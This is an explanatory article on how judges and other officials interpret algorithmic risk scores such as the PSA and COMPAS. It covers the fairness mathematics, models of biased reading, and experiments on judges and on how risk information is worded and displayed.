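# How judges and other officials read the same algorithmic risk score differently for different groups

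## What a risk score is and how it reaches the person who decides

In criminal justice, a risk score is a number that a court or agency computes from recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a specific bad outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges in many American courts see these scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial and, in some states, when they sentence someone. Parole boards and probation services use them too. The official makes the decision after reading the score along with the rest of the file.

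Suppose two men, one black and one white, come before the same judge. Both are charged with trespass and theft, and both score 2 out of 6 for risk of missing court and 3 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest. The judge releases the white man without money bail and sets cash bail for the black man. One such pair proves little, since the judge may have known something about either man that the score didn't include. If the pattern held over thousands of cases, it would raise the question of whether officials read the same score differently depending on a person's group, and if so, why.

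### From the record to the decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow through a court because its scoring rules are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that helps courts use the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it.

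The score is calculated from nine facts: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race, employment or address.

The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* is a sample report on an invented person, aged 41, arrested in April 2026 for trespass and theft. The person has a misdemeanour conviction, a past sentence to incarceration and no other history that counts. The point values come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The conviction adds one point to the count for missed court dates, which converts to a score of 2. In the count for new arrests, the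 conviction adds one point and the past sentence adds two, and the total of three converts to a score of 3. The count for violent arrests is one out of a possible seven, and the person gets no "violence flag" because that requires at least four points.

Two people can get the same scores even if they differ on the facts the tool counts. A 20-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction who has never been to jail also gets three points toward the new-arrest score, two of them for being under 23, and receives the same scores of 2 and 3. The judge can tell these two people apart because the report lists the nine answers as well as the totals.

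Many courts convert scores into a risk label, such as low, moderate or high, before an official sees them. The violence flag, for example, shows the judge only a yes or a no, so three points look the same as none. The score or label is then matched to a recommendation, the action that goes with it. The PSA has no built-in recommendations, so each jurisdiction writes its own table matching every pair of scores to a level of release. That table reflects a policy choice about how much supervision a given risk warrants. The same pair of scores, 2 and 3, leads to different recommendations under the Montana report, Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* and the table of Tuolumne County (2024) in California.

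| Source | Likely to appear in court | Likely to stay arrest-free | Presumed release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana Court Administrator's Office | 90% | 75% | Level 1, passive monitoring |
| Boone County Adult Court Services | 89% | 87% | Level 1, release on a promise to return, without supervision |
| Tuolumne County | 85% | 78% | Level 2, with court reminders and monthly record checks |

A new-arrest score of 3 means a 13% chance of arrest in Boone County and a 25% chance in Montana, so a court doesn't know exactly what a 3 means locally until it has checked its own outcomes. Tuolumne County uses percentages from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and plans to replace them once it has local data.

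Some tables add adjustments. In Tuolumne County, staff may raise most people one level because of the seriousness of the offence, whatever their score. A table from the City of New Orleans raises anyone with a violence flag one risk level. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises courts to drop automatic increases of this kind, on the grounds that they undermine the research behind the tool and the law calls for individual decisions. Judges could still depart from the table case by case.

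The judge then decides, usually with more information than the score. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe what judges see in four Utah counties, where they make the first decision without a hearing. They have the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two, whatever they find in an online search of criminal records and, in a randomly chosen portion of cases, the PSA report. Some of this information bears on risk in ways the PSA cannot capture. For instance, a person with no record who is charged with serious violence will score very low on the PSA.

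An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Overrides are common, and in Utah most were harsher than the recommendation. In 46.1% of the cases where the judge saw the report, the judge set cash bail although the recommendation was release without it. The local framework recommended such release in about 64% of those cases, so judges overrode roughly seven in ten of its lenient recommendations. They were more lenient than the recommendation in under 6% of all cases. Because judges use this much discretion, how they read a score matters at least as much as how the tool computes it.

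### COMPAS and the other tools

COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), is more elaborate and less open. It uses a questionnaire as well as criminal history. The R Street Institute (2023) lists substance use, family, employment, education and living situation among its categories, but the specifics are undisclosed. Scores run from 1 to 10. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) explains that they come from ranking a person's raw score against a comparison group, with each number covering a tenth of that group. An 8 is therefore a rank, not an 80% chance of anything, though a hurried reader could easily misread it that way. The software labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

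Pretrial tools estimate risk over the weeks or months before a case ends, while tools for sentencing and probation, such as the widely used Level of Service Inventory-Revised, generally estimate reoffending over a longer period. The calculations are mostly simple in both settings. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most tools in use are older statistical checklists. The only machine-learning system they could identify in use served Pennsylvania's parole board. Accuracy is moderate, and the review cites a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If one person goes on to fail and another does not, the tool ranks the first as riskier about two times in three, so it is not unreasonable for a judge to doubt a particular score.

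### Three ways to an unequal outcome

Black and white defendants can fare differently under a risk tool for reasons that have nothing to do with how a judge reads it.

Bias can enter a risk score through the data or the model. Developers build these tools from records of arrests and convictions, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who offends. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, members of that group will get more points for their past and have more recorded failures afterwards. Leaving race out of the formula does not remove this bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even age correlates with race in American criminal data, since black defendants tend to be younger.

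The choice of cut-off can also affect groups differently, even when the score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive a score of 30%, about 30% go on to have the predicted outcome. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high and 30% of those labeled low are arrested again, so each label means the same risk in either group. The tool labels 50 people high in group A but only 20 in group B. Of the 55 people in group A who are not arrested again, 20 were labeled high, or 36%. In group B, it is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%. If the high label leads to jail, people who would not have been arrested again are jailed almost three times as often in group A, even if officials read the labels correctly.

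Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-scored people who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders with a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low score. If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across groups. Similarly, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score without a cut-off can satisfy calibration and both kinds of error balance only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

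This mathematics developed around a public dispute. In May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued in *Machine Bias*, a report for the news organisation ProPublica, that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that in Broward County, Florida, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend within two years had scored medium or high. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored low. Northpointe replied that a higher score meant much the same for both groups, a claim roughly supported by ProPublica's own data, in which 63% of higher-scored black defendants and 59% of higher-scored white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to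 45.1% but had little effect on the disputed error rates. Both sides made true claims about different kinds of fairness, but neither claim addressed what judges did with the scores.

Calibration also matters when officials read the same score differently for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues note that calibration justifies treating people with the same score alike; where it fails, a decision-maker has a reason to treat them differently. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label. A Broward County judge who took a woman's high score less seriously than a man's would have been reading the scores unequally but more accurately. A gap in decisions at the same score is therefore evidence of a biased reading only if the score corresponds to about the same risk in both groups, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report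 that very few validation studies publish calibration figures.

### What can bend a reading

Several habits of mind could produce an unequal reading, and studies often test them separately.

A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by how equivalent information is worded or displayed. The Montana report gives the sample person a 75% likelihood of staying arrest-free. A judge might react more sharply to the equivalent 25% likelihood of arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research prefers to describe the likelihood of success because talk of failure may reinforce an assumption that people will fail. A framing effect widens a gap between groups only if the wording counts more heavily against some groups than others.

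Social bias is a judgement about a person shaped by stereotypes or attitudes about that person's group. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that agrees with what one already believes. It need not involve groups. For example, a judge alarmed by the police account may rely on a high score but dismiss a low one. The two biases can combine when a stereotype supplies the initial belief. A judge may then treat a score of 3 as proof that one man is dangerous but dismiss the same score as a technicality for a man from another group.

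Automation bias means following automated advice without giving enough weight to contrary information, as when a judge accepts a score after the defence has shown that one of the convictions behind it belongs to someone else. Alone, this bias would make decisions follow the tool more closely and so pass on any inequality in the tool. A judge who defers to the tool for one group but questions it for another creates a new inequality.

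### Why bail and sentencing need separate treatment

American bail law centres on risk. The accused is still presumed innocent, and in the Supreme Court's words "liberty is the norm" before trial. The judge asks whether the person will come back to court and, where state law allows, whether release would endanger the public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that people who are released should face the least restrictive conditions that give reasonable assurance on these points. The outcomes the PSA predicts match those legal questions fairly well. If two defendants pose the same risk and the judge requires cash bail from only one, the judge needs to justify the difference.

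Sentencing comes after conviction and has more purposes. The judge weighs risk alongside desert, meaning the punishment the crime merits, and deterrence, meaning discouraging future crime by this person or others. Angwin and colleagues counted nine states in 2016 where judges received risk assessments at sentencing. One was Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court approved the practice that year, with warnings, in the *Loomis* case. A judge there could agree that two burglars are equally likely to reoffend and still give the longer sentence to the one who broke into an occupied house.

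Sentencing records are therefore harder for researchers to interpret. Researchers can't infer a judge's estimate of risk from a decision if the judge was also pursuing other aims, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the "omitted payoff" problem. Some facts can raise a defendant's risk score but reduce the blame a judge assigns. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher COMPAS score, yet a judge may regard a young offender as less to blame. If a judge gives a lenient sentence to a 20-year-old with a high score, the judge could have doubted the score, or fully believed it but thought that young offenders deserve less punishment.

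## Theory: why equal scores can lead to unequal decisions

An official who reads a risk score usually has a view of the defendant already. That view may come from the charge, the police account, experience of similar cases or a stereotype. A simple model splits the decision into two steps. The official first combines this prior estimate of risk with the score:

final estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × prior estimate

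The weight w runs from 0, for an official who ignores the score, to 1, for an official who adopts it outright. The official then detains the defendant, or imposes some other burden, if the final estimate is above a threshold.

Suppose defendants A and B both have a score of 40%, and the judge's prior estimates are 30% for A and 50% for B. If the judge gives the score and the prior estimate equal weight, the final estimates are 35% for A and 45% for B. A judge who detains people above 40% releases A and detains B. Using the score has reduced the gap between the judge's two estimates from 20 percentage points to 10, but they are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

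### Four sources of a gap

In this example, the gap comes entirely from the judge's priors. The judge detains B at any score above 30% but A only at scores above 50%, so court records would show unequal treatment only between these cut-offs. The gap should narrow as the judge relies more on the score. With a weight of 0.8 on the score, the cut-offs move to 37.5% for B and 42.5% for A.

How far a score corrects a biased prior also depends on what the official thinks the score measures. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a decision-maker who exaggerates the difference between two groups and then sees a prediction that averages over both. That prediction gives information only about the overall level of risk, so it can't correct the exaggerated difference. If the judge in the example reads the 40% as an average across A's and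 B's groups, it matches the average of the judge's own priors, and the estimates stay at 30% and 50%. Separate predictions for each group could correct the judge. Leaving group membership out of an algorithm may therefore preserve a disparity, or even produce a larger one than including it would.

Gillis and colleagues also ran a lab experiment in which participants guessed how well people had done on a maths test. Each participant saw the average result of similar test-takers, calculated either for men and women together or for each sex separately. Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw the combined average rated them below men overall. Among participants who saw separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The results were preliminary, and participants erred mostly by misjudging how education and age relate to performance, not by rating women below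 men with similar profiles. The experiment therefore supports the general point about missing information more than any claim about prejudice.

Selective adherence, which means following advice more when it fits a stereotype or prior belief, can create a gap where none existed. Suppose the judge's prior is 30% for both men, so without a score both go free. Both then receive a score of 50%. The judge finds a high score more believable for someone from B's group and gives it a weight of 0.75 for B but only 0.25 for A. The judge's estimates become 45% for B and 35% for A, so only B goes to jail. With a score of 10%, the same judge might trust A's score more than B's and arrive at 15% for A and 25% for B. Both men would then go free, so the court record would show no sign of the unequal reading.

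A gap in decisions between groups that appears or grows once officials start seeing scores suggests selective adherence. To detect this change, researchers need decisions made both with and without the score. The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen call this kind of unequal effect "disparate interaction". They measured how much people moved their risk estimates toward a score after seeing it.

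Judges can also give a score different weight for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a judge who has a default decision and some probability of switching to the tool's recommendation when the two differ. That probability rises as the judge sees recommendations in a larger share of cases. It falls if the tool flags more people as high risk than the judge can act on, or if the judge sees the tool make mistakes. If black and white defendants mostly appear in different courts, and judges in one court have lost faith in the tool, a statewide comparison could show that judges follow it at different rates for the two groups, even though every judge treats them alike.

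Double counting happens when the official's prior rests on facts that the score already includes. Prior convictions are the obvious example, since the PSA report lists them alongside the scores. The 41-year-old in the Montana report and the hypothetical 20-year-old both score 3 for new arrests, the first mainly because of a past sentence to incarceration and the second mainly because of youth. A judge who counts the past sentence again will treat the older defendant more harshly. Even without any stereotype, this produces a racial gap if members of one group more often reach a given score through their record and members of the other more often reach it through their age. The gap should disappear when researchers compare people with the same record and score.

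Finally, the judge may hold the same beliefs about A and B but detain B at a lower level of risk. Hostility could cause this, or a belief that A would lose a job by going to jail and B would lose very little. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) extends the idea to many officials who do not apply exact cut-offs. It plots a "risk-decision curve" for each group, which shows the probability of a particular decision at each level of risk. If the detention curve is higher for B's group than for A's at the same risk, officials are treating B's group more harshly.

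If judges apply a lower risk threshold to B's group, releasing its members only when their risk is very low, the members they release should fail less often than released members of A's group. The comparison is most informative for people near the cut-off, because a group with many very low-risk members will have a low average failure rate whatever threshold judges use.

This evidence can show that judges hold one group to a stricter standard, but not why. A judge who believes the scores completely but applies a cut-off of 30% to B's group and 50% to A's makes the same decisions as the judge in the opening example, who had one threshold and two priors. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking judges for an estimate of risk as well as a decision. They can also check whether the gap between groups shrinks when judges rely more on the score, which happens if the gap comes from priors but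 not if it comes from thresholds.

### When an unequal reading is justified

Two people with the same score can pose very different risks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts a tool uses from relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives an extreme example. The judge and the algorithm each have a private signal between 0 and 1, and the defendant fails whenever the two add up to at least 1. If the algorithm's signal is 0.4 for two defendants and the judge's signals are 0.5 and 0.7, the first defendant will succeed and the second will fail, so a judge who treated them alike because their scores matched would get one of them wrong.

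A serious argument for discretion is that a score summarises only part of the evidence, so a rule requiring equal decisions for equal scores ignores the rest. The argument is stronger if the score is also miscalibrated for a group, as high COMPAS scores were for women in Broward County.

For this defence to work, the judge's extra information has to predict the outcome, and the score must not already include it. The first condition is hard to meet because relevant information can be hard to separate from noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class remorse as potentially relevant information and demeanour as noise, but a judge reads both from the defendant's face, often in a hearing of a few minutes. The judge also has to apply the information evenly. If a steady job lowers the judge's estimate of risk for white defendants, it should lower the estimate as much for black defendants with similar jobs.

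If a score of 40% is calibrated for both groups, accurate private information will raise the judge's estimate for some people with that score and lower it for others, but the estimates must still average 40% in each group. A judge whose estimates for one group average 45% at that score is overestimating that group's risk, however good the reasons seem in each case.

Detention rates at the same score could still differ even if the judge makes no mistake. For example, the judge might be able to sort one group into halves with risks of 20% and 60% but know nothing useful about the other group, whose members all stay at 40%. If the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 40%, half of the first group is detained and nobody in the second. A gap in decisions at the same calibrated score is therefore a reason to ask for evidence that the people the judge treats more harshly fail more often. That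 evidence is difficult to get because nobody observes what detained people would have done if released.

An official who reads scores differently by race may not be able to justify it by accuracy alone. Gillis and colleagues note that a court may want to limit differences between groups even when the measured risks differ, because the data may reflect past discrimination or because the law requires it. The official would need to answer that objection as well as the statistical ones.

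### What experiments and case files show about officials

The defence of discretion depends on the official's own information being independent of stereotypes. Bridges and Steen (1998), in *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders*, give reason to doubt that it is. They analysed 233 narrative reports that probation officers in three counties of a western American state wrote for juvenile courts in 1990 and 1991. In these reports, officers described the young person's history, explained the offence, judged the likelihood of another and recommended a sentence. They tended to attribute offences by black youths to character and attitude, and offences by white youths to circumstances such as family trouble or bad company. These explanations helped account for differences in risk assessments and sentence recommendations, even after adjustment for the offence and legal history.

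An explanation based on character implies that the cause of the crime will persist, while one based on circumstances suggests that the cause may pass. When a judge reads such a report next to a risk score, the report seems to add information about the individual, but part of it may be a stereotype presented as fact about that person. The study is observational, so some of the young people may have differed in ways that the case files did not record. Still, it links race to the officials' stated reasons, and those reasons to their estimates of risk, which most studies of court outcomes cannot do.

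The evidence on judges is more mixed. In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*, Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009) gave 133 American trial judges at judicial education conferences the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and words when, for instance, white faces share a key with good words and black faces with bad ones. The 85 white judges were on average 216 milliseconds faster with that pairing than with the reverse, and 74 of them were faster with it. The black judges had no clear preference on average.

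The researchers then checked whether race affected decisions. Half the judges saw words associated with black Americans flash on a screen too briefly to read easily, and the rest saw neutral words. All of them then read about a 13-year-old shoplifter and a 16-year-old armed robber. The type of words made no significant difference overall. For the shoplifter, the average sentence on a seven-point severity scale was 2.34 after the black-associated words and 2.40 after the neutral ones. Judges with a stronger white preference on the test tended to sentence more harshly after the black-associated words, but this fell just short of statistical significance in both cases.

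The same judges also predicted whether the boys would reoffend, and their test scores were not significantly related to those predictions. If the effect on sentences is real, it looks more like a difference in threshold than in belief about risk, but the data are too weak to settle this. A programming error also cut the flash from 153 milliseconds to 64 for the judges from the eastern jurisdiction, who were more than half the sample, so the overall null result may understate the effect.

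In a third case, Rachlinski and colleagues stated the defendant's race openly. White judges convicted a black defendant of battery 73% of the time and a white one 80% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Black judges convicted the black defendant 50% of the time and the white one 92% of the time. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that judges can compensate for implicit bias when motivated. This is plausible, though a judge at a conference who notices that a question is about race has more reason to be careful than one with many cases to hear in a morning.

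Experiments also show that judges defend their earlier views. Sixty-four Swedish judges read criminal cases in which either they or a colleague had decided whether to detain the defendant. When they had ordered detention themselves, they rated the evidence of guilt as stronger and were more likely to convict. This confirmation bias came from the judge's own earlier decision rather than from a stereotype.

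Judges are also prone to anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls a later estimate toward it. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some judges first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Almost all rejected the motion as baseless, but this group awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not considered it. In *Judging by Heuristic*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2002) reported that 167 magistrate judges were as prone to anchoring as other people but less prone to framing effects.

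That relative resistance to framing has limits. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, gave 135 judges the same manslaughter case and asked half to state the sentence in years and half in months. The unit carried no information about the crime, but the average sentence was 9.7 years among judges who used years and 5.5 years among those who used months.

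Anchoring and framing can affect judgements about people in any group. An official who anchors on a risk score gives it a large weight for everyone, which would reduce a gap caused by different priors. The problem arises when the official anchors on an estimate based on a stereotype before seeing the score. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm's advice more closely if they saw it before making a provisional judgement of their own. The order in which a judge reads the police account, the probation report and the score could therefore affect the decision.

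### When a recommendation changes the cost of an error

The simple model treats the threshold as something the official brings to the case. McLaughlin and Spiess derive it from the costs of two errors and then let the tool's recommendation change those costs. Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to fail. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost detains when the risk is above

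threshold = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 3, the threshold is 40%, as in the opening example.

Now suppose the tool recommends detention. A judge who releases the defendant anyway faces an additional penalty, Δ₂, if the defendant fails, because the judge went against a warning. The threshold becomes c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂). If Δ₂ is 3, it drops from 40% to 25%. The recommendation may also improve decisions by giving the judge new information about the defendant. But a judge who still puts the risk at 30% after considering this information will now detain a defendant they would have released at the 40% threshold.

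A recommendation to release can instead raise the threshold for detention to (c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁), by adding a cost Δ₁ to an unnecessary detention. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this cost to be smaller in practice. A judge may face scrutiny if someone released against advice commits a crime, but never finds out that a jailed person would have been harmless. The Utah judges' overrides were mostly harsher than the recommendation, as this asymmetry would suggest, though the judges may simply have tolerated less risk than the people who wrote the local framework.

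McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological reason for the extra costs. In prospect theory, a standard account of choice in behavioural economics, people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, each extra cost equals the original cost of the error. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 25% after a recommendation to detain and 57% after a recommendation to release.

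As a result, judges follow recommendations more closely than the information in them warrants, so they fail to use some of what only they know. The distortion is worst in uncertain cases, since a judge who is sure of the outcome has no error to fear. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. They suggest that designers issue the more distorting recommendation less often, and that tools give no recommendation in borderline cases. These results come from a model and depend on how large the extra penalties for error really are.

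The model contains no groups, but they could enter through the criticism a judge expects. Suppose A and B have the same score, the tool recommends detention for both, and the judge puts both risks at 35%. If the judge expects public criticism for a failed release of B but not for a failed release of A, the threshold is 25% for B and 40% for A, so the judge detains B and releases A. The economist Alex Albright has used bail records from Kentucky to test a related explanation, that a lenient recommendation shields judges from blame when a release goes wrong.

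## Experiments on how the score is worded and displayed

Court records rarely show the effect of wording alone, because a court that rewrites its risk reports may also change its training or release policy. Researchers instead use vignette experiments, in which participants decide written cases that differ only in features the researcher varied. Most experiments on wording come from mental health law and from hearings about sexual offenders, where a clinician reports a risk and a court decides whether to confine someone. The participants are mainly clinicians and people eligible for jury service, and few are judges.

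### Percentages, frequencies and vivid wording

*The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011) found that participants deciding whether to confine someone in a psychiatric hospital chose commitment more often when told the person was 26% likely to be violent than when told the person was 74% likely to be nonviolent. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) attributes this framing effect to people's strong aversion to loss. By the same logic, the Montana report's wording in terms of success should make a judge more lenient.

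Stating the same risk as a percentage or as a frequency can also lead to different decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) told some forensic psychologists and psychiatrists that patients similar to "Mr. Jones" had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and told others that 20 out of 100 such patients would commit one. Twice as many clinicians refused to discharge him after reading the frequency version, according to a summary by the company Turtl.

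Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies evoke more frightening images because "20 out of 100 patients" makes readers picture 20 violent people, while a 20% chance is abstract. The clinicians' own estimates, however, were lower on average when they answered in frequencies than when they answered in percentages.

If imagery explains the result, a vivid description of violence should have a similar effect. Monahan and colleagues tested this with 226 experienced clinical psychologists in *Communicating Violence Risk* (2002). Those who worked in forensic settings were less likely to release a patient after a vivid description of the violence than after a bland one. A graphic police account next to a risk score might influence a judge in the same way, though the experiment did not test judges.

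People can misjudge which of two frequencies is larger. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* reports that most people consider a risk of 1,286 out of 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 out of 100, although the first is about 13% and the second about 24%.

These results may not carry over to bail. In *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The vignettes gave a low or high risk, worded as success or failure and given as a probability or a frequency. Neither the wording nor the format changed whether participants recommended release with conditions or without them. The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because choosing between two kinds of release is less drastic than choosing between hospital and home. Court staff may also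 be more used to reading risk scores. This result gives courts little reason to expect that describing success instead of failure will change many release decisions.

### What people hear in a label

A risk label leaves out the number. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) studied labels using the Static-99R, a tool that estimates the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes how prospective jurors drew different conclusions from the same score depending on whether they saw a category, an estimated rate of reoffending, or a comparison with other offenders. The format also changed how much their conclusions differed between high and low scores. Lay people seemed more receptive to a label than to statistics, according to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences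 Perceptions of Offender Risk*.

A label is easy to understand, but a defendant labeled high risk may still have a low absolute risk. Suppose a tool labels 100 of 1,000 released defendants high risk. If 9 of those 100 and 21 of the other 900 are later arrested for a violent crime, the chance of such an arrest is 9% for defendants with the label and 2.3% for everyone else.

The label is accurate in the sense that these defendants are almost four times as likely as the others to be arrested for violence. But 91 out of 100 will not be arrested for violence. A judge who detains people only when the risk is above 40% would release all of them after seeing the 9% figure, but might detain many after seeing the words "high risk".

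The cut-off for a "high risk" label is also a policy choice, and data on reoffending cannot settle it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk should count as high, and whether violent crimes need a lower cut-off than other crimes. COMPAS assigns labels by a person's rank within a comparison group rather than by their probability of reoffending, so if that group rarely reoffends, even people labelled high risk may pose little risk.

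*Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested 155 former jurors on expert evidence about a hypothetical defendant. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, those who heard only that he was "medium risk", or only what interventions he needed, severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Among those given his risk as a number, visual aids and examples of base rates made no further difference. The jurors' choices about sentencing and release did not differ between formats, so overestimating risk does not always lead to a harsher decision.

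A number does not reliably prevent overestimation either. In both parts of *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* (2019), participants overestimated the risk in every format. The first part, with 103 participants, compared numbers, categories and advice about managing the risk. Public Safety Canada reports that the most accurate messages express a risk in several ways. For example, a message might give a category together with a 46% chance of violent reoffending within five years, a place in the top 19% of offenders, and a risk 2.3 times that of the typical offender. Readers can then see both how a person compares with others and how likely the outcome is.

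Some readers also judge an assessment by whether it supports their decision. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013), mock jurors decided whether to commit a man as a sexual predator. Those who chose commitment found the risk assessment highly acceptable if it indicated high risk and relatively unacceptable if it indicated low risk, although its substance was the same. Their rejection of low-risk assessments is clear evidence of confirmation bias, but their acceptance of high-risk ones is less clear, because some may have chosen commitment after finding the assessment convincing.

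### Tables, graphs and explanations

An experiment in criminal sentencing also tested how risk scores are displayed, and judges took part. A 2010 law required Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool, and the commission tested several ways of presenting the results before introducing it. Ruback and colleagues surveyed 200 practitioners in four counties, including 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders and 24 judges. The respondents were 21% of those who received the invitation, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

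Participants each read one-page summaries of six real cases and estimated the chance that the offender would be arrested again within three years. They then saw the offender's risk score and the rearrest rate for people with that score, made a second estimate and chose a sentence. Some participants saw only the total score, while others also saw some or all of the points that made it up. The rearrest rates appeared in either a table or a bar graph.

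The amount of detail made no significant difference to the estimates. The choice between table and graph mattered only for the two burglaries. Estimates were about 3 percentage points higher with the graph in one case and about 3 points lower in the other, which looks more like noise than a reason to choose either format. Participants nevertheless preferred full detail and, by a smaller margin, the graph, so practitioners' stated preferences are a poor guide to what will change their judgement.

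The score had a modest effect. In one drug case, the average estimate fell from 63.7% to 50.1% after participants saw that only 26% of people with the same score had been arrested again. In the simple model that combines a score with a prior estimate, this means participants gave the score a weight of about 0.36. The weights were about 0.15, 0.21 and 0.39 in the three other cases where the average estimate changed significantly. In the remaining two cases, the first estimates were already close to the actual rate of 69%.

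Ruback and colleagues offer several reasons for this caution. Participants may have trusted their own expertise more, or thought that a particular offender was an exception. They had also already read the facts behind the score, so it may have seemed to add nothing. When people's prior beliefs are this strong, better graphics are unlikely to remove a gap between groups. The experiment can't show whether such a gap existed, because each participant saw the same six people and the researchers did not vary their race.

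Language models can now write an explanation to accompany a score and adjust its tone. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested this with 215 online workers, who rated ten defendants from the COMPAS data on a ten-point scale. The workers rated each defendant first from a short profile alone, then with a risk score and a neutral explanation, and finally with the same score and an explanation in a randomly assigned tone. The tones were neutral, formal, authoritative, casual and humorous.

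The neutral explanation for a 51-year-old charged with drunk driving attributed the low risk to age and a short criminal record. In the humorous version, the same person was "more into knitting than committing crimes". Some participants found jokes inappropriate for the subject, and some took an informal tone as a sign of bias.

Tone had no significant overall effect on how much participants changed their ratings (p = 0.95). It did affect their confidence in those ratings (p = 0.042), though no two tones differed significantly. Women seemed to change their ratings more than men in response to the authoritative tone, but this difference was also not significant. With only 35 to 59 people per tone and many traits to compare, a few such patterns could easily arise by chance.

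Okoso and colleagues also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a tone that made half the participants harsher and half more lenient would look the same as one that made everybody harsher. The profiles gave each defendant's age and sex but not race, so the experiment could not test whether an authoritative explanation is more persuasive when it agrees with a racial stereotype.

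### Experiments that varied both wording and group

Most experiments on how scores are presented did not vary the described person's group, so they can show that wording changes decisions but not whether it changes them more for one group than for another.

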